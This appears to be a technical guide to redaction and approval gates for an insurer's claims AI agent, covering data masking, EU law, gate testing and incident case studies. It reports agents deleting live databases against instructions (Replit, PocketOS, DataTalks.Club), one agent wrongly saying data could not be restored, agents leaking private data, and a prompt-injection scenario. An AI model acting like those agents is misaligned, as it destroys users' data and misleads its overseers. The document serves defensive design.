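Most of these rows rest on 16 or 17 documents, so the small difference on code could be chance. The much larger drop from emails to logs is less likely to be. Logs are full of long, random-looking strings, including both secrets and harmless identifiers. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter can mask harmless strings like these and can miss a secret when the surrounding code splits it into pieces.

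Tables separate a value from the word that explains it. If "DOB" appears once at the top of a column with 40 dates below it, a pattern that matches a date right after "DOB" will probably miss most of them.

For its own records, the insurer can avoid this problem by masking the data before it becomes text. The claims system stores dates of birth in a field with that name, so the gate can mask the field without detecting anything. This works best in the harness or the gateway, where the gate can identify which tool returned the data. *SlotGuard* (2026) notes that a proxy between the agent and the model's provider receives only the finished request, in which tool calls and their results are no longer clearly separate.

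Sensitive data can appear in images, such as a scanned hospital letter or a photo of a damaged car that shows its number plate. Text detectors can't check an image until software extracts the words, so they miss this data if the harness sends the image straight to the model.

Extracting the text first helps, but it introduces errors. If the software reads a zero as the letter O, an account number will no longer match its pattern. Brynjólfsson and colleagues found that language models tended to lose a document's structure when extracting text, and they preferred the slightly garbled output of an ordinary PDF tool. The insurer could send only the extracted text by default and release the image only for tasks that need it, such as assessing damage.

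The filter also misses some sensitive data in other languages, such as in a claimant's report from a hospital in Spain. Unusual names can be a problem even in English text. De Bourcy and colleagues say the filter may be more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data, so some groups of claimants would get less protection than others. A single recall figure wouldn't show this difference either.

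Some access keys start with a fixed prefix that a pattern can match, but a password can be any string. *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool that records what agents do, scans its recordings for secrets with a standard set of patterns. Its documentation lists what the patterns miss, including passwords, several kinds of login token, and database connection strings. An automated test keeps the list consistent with the patterns. Anyone building a redaction gate could usefully keep such a list, so that colleagues know which data they must keep away from the agent by other means.

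The gateway holds the insurer's own keys, so it can search outgoing text for their exact values instead of for anything that resembles a key. It searches for a claimant's name in much the same way. The search should find nothing if credential confinement is working, so a match would mean that a key has escaped confinement.

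## Masking the data while the agent can still do its task

When a detector finds Ms Hughes's new account number, the gate must replace it with something that hides the number from the model but still lets the insurer pay the right account. The table shows five ways to mask the sentence "Maria Hughes says Tom Okafor was driving."

| Method | Masked sentence | What the model can still work out | What an outsider could recover from the replacement |
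|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | says was driving | That somebody was driving | Nothing |
| Single label | [REDACTED] says [REDACTED] was driving | That two values are missing | Nothing, but the gaps show where to guess |
| Numbered placeholders | [PERSON_1] says [PERSON_2] was driving | That two different people are involved | Which mentions match within a conversation |
| Surrogates | Ashley Wise says Martin Cole was driving | The same, in natural language | Which mentions match, if the outsider realises the names are false |
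| Keyed tokens | P-7F3A says P-C91E was driving | The same, and whether either person appears in other files | Which files concern the same person; with the key, often the person's name |

A keyed token is a code that software computes from a value and a secret key, so the same value always produces the same token. A plain hash, which uses no key, does little to protect a short number. A UK account number has eight digits, so an outsider with a laptop could try all 100 million possibilities in minutes.

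Numbered placeholders are a good default for the claims agent. If an email comes from an address other than the one on file, the model can detect the mismatch when the gate labels the addresses [EMAIL_1] and [EMAIL_2], but not when it replaces both with [EMAIL].

The numbering can also mislead the model. Yashwant and colleagues give every distinct string its own number, so "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes [PERSON_1] and "Andre" becomes [PERSON_2]. A model could easily take these for two people. The insurer's gate has the claimant's identity, so it can give "Maria" and "Maria Hughes" the same number.

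Surrogates read more naturally than placeholders but are riskier when an agent can move money. If the gate fails to restore the real account number, a realistic false number could send the payment to a stranger's account, whereas the payment system would reject [ACCOUNT_1] because it isn't an account number.

### SurrogateShield's measurements

Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, argues for replacing personal data with surrogates. The paper's system runs on the user's computer and makes these replacements in questions to a chat assistant. It might change "Sarah Mitchell" to "Ashley Wise" in the question, then change the name back in the reply.

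Jathanna compared it with Presidio's standard labels, such as [PERSON], on 1,124 synthetic queries. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context, measured how much of the original meaning survived. Queries with surrogates scored 94.85%, and those with labels scored 81.59%.

That gap is only weak evidence that an agent would do its job better, because the score compares the masked question with the original, and the experiment didn't measure the quality of the answers. A false name resembles a real name more than a bracketed label does. A false date of birth would probably score well even if it led an agent to quote the wrong premium. Presidio's labels also had no numbers, so the test doesn't show how surrogates compare with numbered placeholders.

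Jathanna also asked Claude Haiku, a small model, to recover 196 values from 100 masked queries. It recovered none of the values behind surrogates and three of those behind labels, one person's name and two places. This difference could easily be due to chance. Jathanna argues that a larger model would do no better, because a random false value contains no information about the real one. But a larger model might infer more from the surrounding words, which can reveal a value however the gate masks it.

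SurrogateShield reported no leaks in the 1,124 queries, but it counted a leak only when a real value appeared word for word. When a user asks which pharmacies are open nearby, the system shifts the house number by two to eight and can send the real street name. This is a reasonable compromise for finding a pharmacy, but the provider still learns roughly where the user is.

### What happens to tasks with several steps

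There is little evidence on how masking affects agents over several steps, and none of the studies here covers insurance. The results so far suggest that an agent does much better when it can use a real value without seeing it.

*Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026) tested agents that worked on health records with remote models. Without a defence, the agents sent a protected value to the remote model in 78.5% of runs. With masking that the software could not reverse, between 45% and 59% of attempts executed successfully. Reversible masking raised this to between 87.5% and 92% and leaked in at most 1% of runs, but it leaked in up to 12% of runs on a second set of tasks. The success figures measure whether the agent's actions ran, so a successful run could still end with a wrong answer.

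*SlotGuard* replayed records of office work and checked whether the model picked the right item to act on. Generic redaction cut success to 2.5% for every model, and placeholders reached only 27% to 37%. Replacements that kept the format of each value, such as a false file path in place of a real one, did as well as the unmasked text for three models and came within 7.5 points of it for a fourth. Placeholders such as [PATH_1] probably did badly because they remove the clues a path gives about a file's contents. The replay didn't require agents to finish whole tasks.

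Masking does less harm when a model only has to classify a text. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained models on original documents from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether a state had violated the human rights convention, then tested them on masked documents. One model scored 0.86 on the originals, 0.86 when labels such as [PERSON] replaced private items, and 0.84 when rows of Xs did, although the documents contained 86 private items on average.

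By contrast, *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that masking data with numbered placeholders made performance collapse on a benchmark where models answer questions from retrieved documents. The answer to such a question is often a name that the gate has masked. Phone agents in *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) did better when the private data needed for the task was left visible, but still worse than with full information.

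For the claims agent, the gate can safely mask values that the model only has to copy, such as account numbers. If the model has to reason about a value, such as the date of a crash, the gate can leave it readable, or a tool can do the reasoning and return only the answer. For example, a tool could compare the crash date with the policy dates and return "yes, the policy was in force", so the model doesn't need to see the dates.

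### Where to mask in the loop

Masking can start with the user's message. If a clerk types "change Maria Hughes's account", the gate should mask the name using the same table of placeholders it uses for tool results. Otherwise, Maria Hughes could get different placeholders in the message and the claim file.

Tool results matter more because agents read more than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that all ten agents tested took in data outside the scope of their tasks. When questioned afterwards, the agents disclosed such data at rates between 17% and 58%. The gate should therefore drop fields that a task doesn't need, then mask the rest. It has to do both before the model receives the result. Saha and colleagues offer masking as a tool that a model can call. This could protect a later recipient, but the model has already received any text it passes to the tool.

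The harness should also keep only masked text in the model's conversation history. Masking only the newest message would leave real values from earlier messages in that history. Jathanna stores two histories, one with real values for the user's screen and one with surrogates for the model.

When an agent keeps notes between runs, [PERSON_1] in Monday's note may be a different person from [PERSON_1] in Tuesday's. The insurer could avoid this by keeping one table per claim while the claim is open. Keyed tokens would also work, but they would let anyone who obtained the notes link a person's claims over several years.

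The arguments of a tool call can leak data even if the final answer doesn't. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) therefore looks for leaks in what each tool received, including support tickets, internal notes and messages to other agents. *ToolMinimize* (2026) removes personal data that a call doesn't need. On 307 calls from three models, it reduced exposure by 81% to 92% on its own measure, and the agents still completed every task. The basic version only checks whether a call needs each field as a whole, so it left an email's text unchanged even when the text mentioned somebody's recent job loss. A version that also checks free text reduced exposure by 85% to 96%.

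The gate should also check the final answer before it leaves the system, because a capable model can't be relied on to withhold private details. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent running GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Agents SDK completed 96.9% of ordinary tasks and leaked protected information in 45.0% of them on the first run. Over repeated runs, it leaked at least once in 54.1% of tasks. An agent using the same model in another framework leaked less often, so the insurer should test the whole system and not just the model.

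Logs should also contain the masked text. Error messages are easy to overlook. If the payment system rejects an account number and includes it in the error, the harness may write the real number to a log that every developer can read.

### Restoring real values

As in Ms Hughes's case, the gate inserts real values from its protected table just before a call runs, and only after the call has any approval it needs. Jathanna encrypts this table and keeps the key in a file on the user's computer, which suits a chat assistant. But an agent that can run commands under the same user account might read both the table and the key. The insurer should keep both on the gateway, where it also keeps the payment system's password.

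Even an agent that can't read a value can still send it somewhere. Suppose an injected instruction persuades the claims agent to email [ACCOUNT_1] to a stranger. If the gate restores placeholders in every outgoing call, it fills in the real number for the stranger. Whether it restores a value must therefore depend on the tool and the recipient. For account numbers, the rule might look like this:

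```
restore [ACCOUNT_n]

in full, if
    tool is change_bank_details
    and a supervisor has approved this exact call
last four digits, if
    tool is send_letter
    and the account belongs to the recipient
    and the letter is going to the address on file
otherwise
    hold the call
```

The gate also has to handle placeholders that it didn't create. If an incoming email contains the text "[ACCOUNT_2]", a gate that doesn't check for this could later replace it with another claimant's number. The gate should rewrite any such text as it arrives and give each claim its own placeholder table, so that one claimant's placeholder never works in another's file.

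Models sometimes alter a placeholder, for example by writing "[ACCOUNT 1]". SurrogateShield handles similar changes by looking for the exact surrogate, then for single words from it, then for an approximate match. A wrong match might put the wrong name in a chat reply, but in a payment it could send money to the wrong person. The claims gate should therefore accept only exact placeholders and return an error for anything else.

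### Passing data between tools through code

Some data never needs to reach the model, even in masked form. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) describes a design that can keep such data out. The agent writes a program that calls tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The results stay in the environment where the program runs, and the model receives only what the program prints or returns.

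In Anthropic's example, a program copies customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers from a spreadsheet to a sales database and prints only the number of records it updated. The claims agent's hailstorm program could work the same way, because it fetches each account number with `account_on_file(claim)` and passes it directly to `refund`.

Masking is a second safeguard in case the program prints too much. The MCP client, the part of the harness that connects to the tools, replaces each email address with a placeholder such as [EMAIL_1]. When the program sends a row containing a placeholder to another tool, the client restores the real address. Anthropic also suggests fixed rules for which tools may receive data from which others, similar to the restoration rule above.

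The post gives no figures for leaks or task success. It warns that code written by an agent needs a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring, all of which cost money to run. Data kept from the model may still reach the model's provider. For example, Anthropic now supports tool calls from within its own code execution service, which runs on Anthropic's servers. An insurer that wants to keep claimants' data in-house would have to run the agent's code on its own machines.

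### The bank-details change in full

Suppose Ms Hughes really did send the email and confirms the change when the supervisor phones. The table shows the text at each point.

| Point | Text |
|---|---|
| Email as it arrives | From maria.hughes@example.com: "This is Maria Hughes, claim C-20817. Please pay my £6,400 into my new account, 31559082. Maria" |
| Email as the model receives it | From [EMAIL_1]: "This is [PERSON_1], claim C-20817. Please pay my £6,400 into my new account, [ACCOUNT_1]. [PERSON_1]" |
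| Tool call | `change_bank_details(claim="C-20817", payee="[PERSON_1]", account="[ACCOUNT_1]")` |
| Supervisor's screen | Maria Hughes, claim C-20817, £6,400 due. Current account ends 4417. New account ends 9082. |
| Instruction to the payment system | Claim C-20817, payee Maria Hughes: change the account to 31559082 if it still ends 4417 |
| Result as the model receives it | Account for [PERSON_1] changed to [ACCOUNT_1] |
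| Letter as the model writes it | "Dear [PERSON_1], we will pay your claim into [ACCOUNT_1]." |
| Letter as Ms Hughes receives it | "Dear Maria Hughes, we will pay your claim into the account ending 9082." |
| Agent's log | The masked email, tool call, result and letter, with request number R-5093 |

The gate uses the same table to mask the payment system's confirmation, so the account number becomes [ACCOUNT_1] again and not [ACCOUNT_2]. Otherwise the model might conclude that the payment system had stored the wrong account.

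The gate leaves the claim number readable because the agent needs it to find the file. The model's provider presumably can't use the number to identify Ms Hughes, but a garage with the same number on its repair order could.

### What the supervisor needs to see

The two gates now conflict because the supervisor can't check a change to [ACCOUNT_1]. The approval gate has to show her the data that the redaction gate hides from the model, so the approval record contains personal data too. The insurer has four ways to limit this exposure.

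| Option | How it works | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Separate display | The supervisor sees real values on a page that the agent can't open | The page may show more than she needs |
| Partial values | The page shows only the last four digits | Different accounts can have the same last four digits |
| Role-based access | Only staff who approve bank changes can reveal the full number | Managers have to remove people who change jobs |
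| Short retention | The insurer deletes the full values after a fixed period | A later investigation has less to work with |

The separate display is essential, since the agent would otherwise receive the real values through the approval process. The supervisor's notification should contain only the request number and a link, because emails and chat messages leave copies in many places.

Partial values are usually enough for the rest. But about one account number in 10,000 ends in 9082, so matching four digits is weak evidence that two accounts are the same. The supervisor could instead ask Ms Hughes for the whole number and type it in, and the gate could compare it with the stored one. This would check all eight digits without displaying them, and the supervisor couldn't approve the change without making the call.

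Deletion is harder if the insurer stores approvals in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The ledger should contain only the request number, the decision and a hash of the approved details. The real values should be in a separate store, where the insurer can delete them. The hash needs a secret key, as tokens do, because account numbers are short enough for someone to find a match by hashing every possible number. The retention period should be long enough for the insurer to investigate a disputed payment.

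### Identifying people from what remains

Masking every name and number may still leave a person easy to identify. Jathanna cites privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's estimate that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States. Jathanna also notes that a message from the only radiologist at a named regional hospital identifies its author without a name. SurrogateShield warns about ten known combinations of this kind, but no list could cover them all.

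A masked claim file might still mention a crash outside a village school on 3 March, a red van, and a driver who has been off work with back trouble ever since. A neighbour would recognise Mr Okafor at once, and anyone who found a local news report of the crash might too. Surrogates don't solve this, because the false name appears alongside the same true facts.

An agent can also assemble a sensitive fact from several harmless ones. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests this with tasks in which no single tool result reveals the secret. In one case, two models received the same tool results and both finished the task, but one also worked out and reported a person's status in the justice system, which nobody had asked for. A gate that checks each result separately would not catch this.

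The only real remedy is to send fewer details. The gate can replace a date of birth with an age band or a village with a county, and leave out the account of the injury when the agent is only paying for the van. The insurer has to check that the agent can still do each task with less information.

### European law on masked data

Under EU law, masking counts as pseudonymisation if nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, such as the insurer's table of placeholders. The organisation must also keep that information separately and protect it with technical and organisational measures.

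The leading case is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU body that deals with failing banks. After the rescue of Banco Popular in 2017, it invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random code instead of a name. Only the SRB could link the codes to the commenters. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte might receive their data.

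The Court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could still identify who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither reverse the masking nor identify the writers by other means, such as cross-checking against other information. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. It returned the case to the lower court on another point.

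Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach because the same text can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but according to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the Court called the regulation's definition of personal data essentially identical to the GDPR's. The findings therefore apply to companies too.

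Under the GDPR, masked claim files are still personal data for an insurer because it holds the table that reverses the masking. The insurer must still protect the data, limit its use and eventually delete it, including in the agent's logs. It is less certain whether the files are personal data for the model's provider. The EU Court of Justice accepts that a way of identifying someone doesn't count if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate effort. But a claim file with a date, a village and an injury may be easy to match with a news report, so the insurer shouldn't assume that its provider receives anonymous data. If the provider passed the text to someone better able to identify the claimants, the data would count as personal for that transfer.

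The insurer also has to tell claimants who may receive their data, or at least which kinds of recipient. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, and depends on whether the organisation itself can identify the person at that point. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte even if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte. By the same reasoning, the insurer's privacy notice should cover the model's provider, however well the gate masks the files. The judgment doesn't bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

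The SRB's handling of the comments is still a useful model. The staff who assessed them had no access to the commenters' identities or to the key, and the random codes let the SRB prove later that it had dealt with every comment. An insurer could divide access to its approval ledger and its table of real values in the same way.

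## Testing whether the gates hold

Ordinary work rarely exposes a fault in a gate. If the insurer's gate would accept a different account number after approval, nobody finds out until someone submits one. The insurer therefore has to test such cases deliberately, preferably on a copy of its systems, before the agent goes live and after every change to a rule, tool or model.

| Test | Measure | Fault it reveals |
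|---|---|---|
| 1. List every route to a gated action | Routes that pass the gate, out of all routes | A way to act without approval |
| 2. Change an action after approval | Altered actions that ran | An approval that works for a different action |
| 3. Leave a request unanswered | Actions that ran without a valid decision | A gate that treats silence as consent |
| 4. Plant harmless bad requests | Share that reviewers reject | Reviewers who don't check, or can't |
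| 5. Plant marked false records | Marked values found where they shouldn't be | Data that the redaction gate missed |
| 6. Run work that should succeed | Share blocked, and time to decision | A gate that staff will want to switch off |

The order matters because there is little point in measuring how well supervisors review changes of bank details if some changes never reach them.

### Counting the routes

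The insurer starts with one effect, such as a change of bank details, and lists everything that can cause it. The list might include the agent's own tool, the payment system's web page, an overnight import, an old administrator account, a direct database login and the payment company's support desk. If four of these six go through the gate, the insurer has to close the other two, put them behind the gate, or show that the agent cannot use them. A tester can check whether the agent can use a route by trying it on a dummy claim, with only the access that the agent's machine has.

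OWASP's guidance on language model applications calls the underlying principle complete mediation, which means the target system checks every request against the rules, whoever sends it.

Two routes to the same effect can behave differently. Railway's customers could undo a deletion made in its dashboard but not one made through its programming interface. An employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a help-forum thread about a storage volume deleted on 13 April, less than two weeks before the PocketOS accident. Railway had documented both behaviours, so anyone listing the routes would have found the difference.

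### Altered and expired requests

For the second test, one tester submits a change on a dummy claim, a colleague approves it, and the tester alters one detail before the gate acts. The pair repeats this for the claim, the payee, the account and every other field that matters. The gate should block the altered change each time and require a new decision. The pair also needs to run an approved request left unaltered, because a gate that blocked everything would otherwise pass.

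Tsipursky suggests a fuller test in which an agent presents a convincing purchase request and then quietly changes a term. The organisation measures whether employees notice, whether the system cancels the approval, whether the executed transaction matches the approved one, and whether administrators can reconstruct what happened. To check the last of these, the insurer could give the logs to someone who took no part in the test and ask them who approved what, and when.

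Someone other than the gate's developers should choose the alterations, because developers naturally test for the mistakes they thought of while building. In the tests of *Guarded Commits*, the developers chose the alterations themselves.

In the third test, the tester leaves one request alone until it expires, approves another just after the deadline, and approves a third in time but delays execution until the approval lapses. The tester then disconnects the approval service. None of the requested actions should run, and the agent should not tell the claimant that her account has changed. Shortening the time limit makes the test faster, but somebody still has to check the limit on the live system, since some frameworks wait forever by default.

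### Planting requests for reviewers

The fourth test measures the catch rate, the share of bad requests that reviewers reject. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used this method, with one planted command for each tester. An insurer can plant bad requests among the 20 sensitive calls that supervisors review each day.

A planted request needs a fault that a careful supervisor could find through her usual checks. For example, an invented claimant might email from an address that differs from the one on file and ask for payment into a new account. If the supervisor phones the recorded number, a tester answers and denies sending the email. Real claimants should never be used, because a call about a change they didn't request would alarm them. The gate must also block the planted request from being executed, even if the supervisor approves it.

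The insurer should record supervisors' reasons as well as their decisions, because a supervisor who rejects the request because a form looks incomplete hasn't caught the fraud. The insurer should also count rejections of legitimate requests, since a supervisor who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate.

Planting too many bad requests distorts the result, because supervisors may become more alert than they normally would be. If supervisors review about 20 real requests a day and one in 100 is wrong, they see a bad one about every five days. Planting one a day makes nearly 6% of requests bad. Planting one a week keeps the share to about 2%, but collecting 20 results then takes 20 weeks. If supervisors catch 18 of those 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

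### Testing people without warning

Unannounced tests are an accepted practice in computer security. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lists unannounced exercises, such as simulated malicious emails, as a way to train staff. But these tests involve deceiving employees, so the insurer needs to limit the harm.

A department that plants test requests should tell its supervisors that it does so, but not when. This may make them more careful. If the effect lasts, the testing has improved their reviews, but the measured catch rate is then a poor guide to the rate in a department that runs no tests.

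Telling a supervisor the result as soon as she decides lets her learn from it and saves her from worrying about an invented fraud. Individual results are better used for training than for pay or discipline, because a supervisor who fears losing a bonus can protect herself by rejecting anything slightly unusual. Genuine claimants would then wait longer for their money. In the EU, a result linked to a named employee is personal data, so the GDPR applies to it.

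A more dangerous side effect is that a supervisor may mistake a real fraud for a test. She might reject it but not warn the fraud team, or approve it because she assumes the gate won't run it. Staff must treat every request as real until the tester tells them otherwise. One person on the fraud team should know which requests are planted, so that nobody reports an invented claimant to the police.

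### Searching for marked records

To test the redaction gate, the insurer can create fictional claimants with names, phone numbers and other values that appear nowhere else. It puts these values everywhere the agent reads, including database fields, emails, tables and scanned letters. The agent then does its ordinary work on these claimants' claims, and testers search for the values in the text sent to the model, outgoing messages, logs and error reports.

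Suppose 200 marked values pass through the gate and six reach the model unmasked. Overall recall is 97%, but if all six came from the 20 values in scanned letters, recall for scans is only 70%. Measuring recall separately for each document type would show the insurer that the gate's handling of scans needs fixing.

The search can fail too. Before relying on an empty result, a tester should put one marked value in a log and confirm the search finds it. The search should also cover altered forms, such as a surname alone or a phone number without spaces. It will still miss a paraphrase. If a false file says the claimant has epilepsy and the agent writes about "her seizures", only a person or another model reading the text is likely to notice.

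The false records can stay in place after the test. NIST calls this tainting, which means embedding data in an organisation's systems to detect whether information has left them. If a stranger messages an invented claimant six months later, the insurer has evidence of a leak, though not necessarily of how it happened. The records must use phone numbers and email addresses that belong to the insurer, and account numbers that belong to no one.

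### Measuring the cost to legitimate work

For the last test, the insurer runs several hundred past tasks with known correct outcomes, once with the gates and once without. The run without gates shows how many tasks the agent fails for other reasons. If it completes 460 of 500 tasks without the gates and 430 with them, the gates account for 30 failures, or 6% of all tasks. Testers should then read those 30 to see whether a rule blocked a good action or the redaction gate masked information needed for the task.

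The insurer should report the median time to decision, the longest wait, and the number of requests that expired unanswered. The median alone can hide a long delay. If 19 of 20 requests take ten minutes and one claimant waits from Friday evening until Monday, the median is still ten minutes.

### How much a clean result proves

If the gate fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A gate that fails 1% of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of passing 300 tests. So after 300 tests with no failures, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

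The 3/n rule is a quick version of this calculation:

| Independent tests, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. The insurer would then need about 475 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back below 1%.

Even 1% may be too high for the sensitive calls, and the limit applies only to cases like those tested. If all 300 passing tests changed an account number and none changed the payee's name, the limit doesn't cover name changes. An attacker also won't choose cases at random, and will reuse any that works.

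The tests must also be independent. Sending the same request 300 times to a rule that always gives the same answer counts as one test. The 3/n rule suits reviewers, detectors and models, whose results vary from case to case. For fixed rules, it is better to test each kind of fault once or twice and repeat only the tests for faults that depend on timing, such as two servers acting on one approval.

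### Replit's agent, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. According to SaaStr's account, he had repeated the instruction 11 times in capital letters, but Replit had no setting that could enforce it. The agent was also working on live data, because development and production shared a database.

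Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post quoted by NDTV (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he announced automatic separation of the two databases, improvements to data restoration, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's documentation now says that agent sessions connect to the development database.

An approval gate on destructive database commands would have held the deletion until Lemkin decided, and he would very likely have refused it during a freeze. But test data and customers' data shared one database, so the gate could not have distinguished between them. It would have required his approval for every deletion over more than 100 hours of work, and he might well have stopped reading the requests. Separate databases would have protected the customers' records without requiring his approval.

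SaaStr's account suggests a more basic fault than an overly broad sandbox. There was no separate live database, so a narrower sandbox could not have kept the agent away from live data. Listing the routes to live data would have revealed this before the agent started.

A redaction gate would have made no difference, because deleting a record doesn't require reading it. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later did, so the agent could not have been relied on to fill in the "way to undo" part of an approval request.

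### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* describes an incident on the evening of 26 February. Grigorev, who runs data engineering courses, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file that records what already exists. He had changed computers and left that file behind.

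Without the file, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, thought it made no sense, and stopped the run. He asked the agent to delete the duplicates and gave it an archive from his old computer for comparison. He did not notice that the agent had replaced the current record with the old record of the live system. The agent then proposed having Terraform delete everything on record, saying that this would be cleaner and simpler. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't intervene. The command deleted the live course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

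Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev also had a chance to stop the deletion. He blames himself for delegating commands that he should have reviewed.

An approval gate that showed only the command and the agent's reason would probably have failed, because he had already accepted that reason. A list of the resources to be deleted might have worked, since a list of resources had led him to stop the agent earlier that evening. If his approval had covered only a fixed list of duplicates, the gate would also have refused the later command, because it deleted other resources. A redaction gate would again have been irrelevant.

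Grigorev now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and Amazon's service, so deleting anything takes an extra step. Every night, software restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. NIST's catalogue also calls for regular backup tests, and the insurer should include one in its plan, because a single gate failure can do much less damage if the data can be restored.

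### PocketOS, April 2026

Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database using an access token that was far too broad, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. OWASP calls the general problem excessive agency and traces it to tools that do more than the task needs, overly broad permissions, and too little checking of high-impact actions.

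An approval gate in Cursor might not have prevented the deletion. The deletion request identified the storage volume by a code, and the agent later said it had guessed the volume was only for testing. A developer shown the same code could have made the same guess. The request would have needed to show the volume's name, that it was live, and which business depended on it.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wants providers to require a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, such as one by text message. A gate at Railway would have covered this route, whichever agent or script used it. It would also have interrupted automated jobs that legitimately delete volumes, so Railway would have had to exempt some of them or accept delays.

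A redaction gate that recognised the token could have hidden it from the model. The token would still have been on the machine with its full permissions, so narrowing those permissions or removing the token is the better remedy.

Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to its API, so automated jobs can continue without waiting for a person. It now also delays the deletion of backups, because they had appeared to be lost along with the database. PocketOS would have noticed the loss before the delay ended because its clients rely on the database every day. If nobody opened an archive for a week, though, it would be permanently deleted before anyone noticed.
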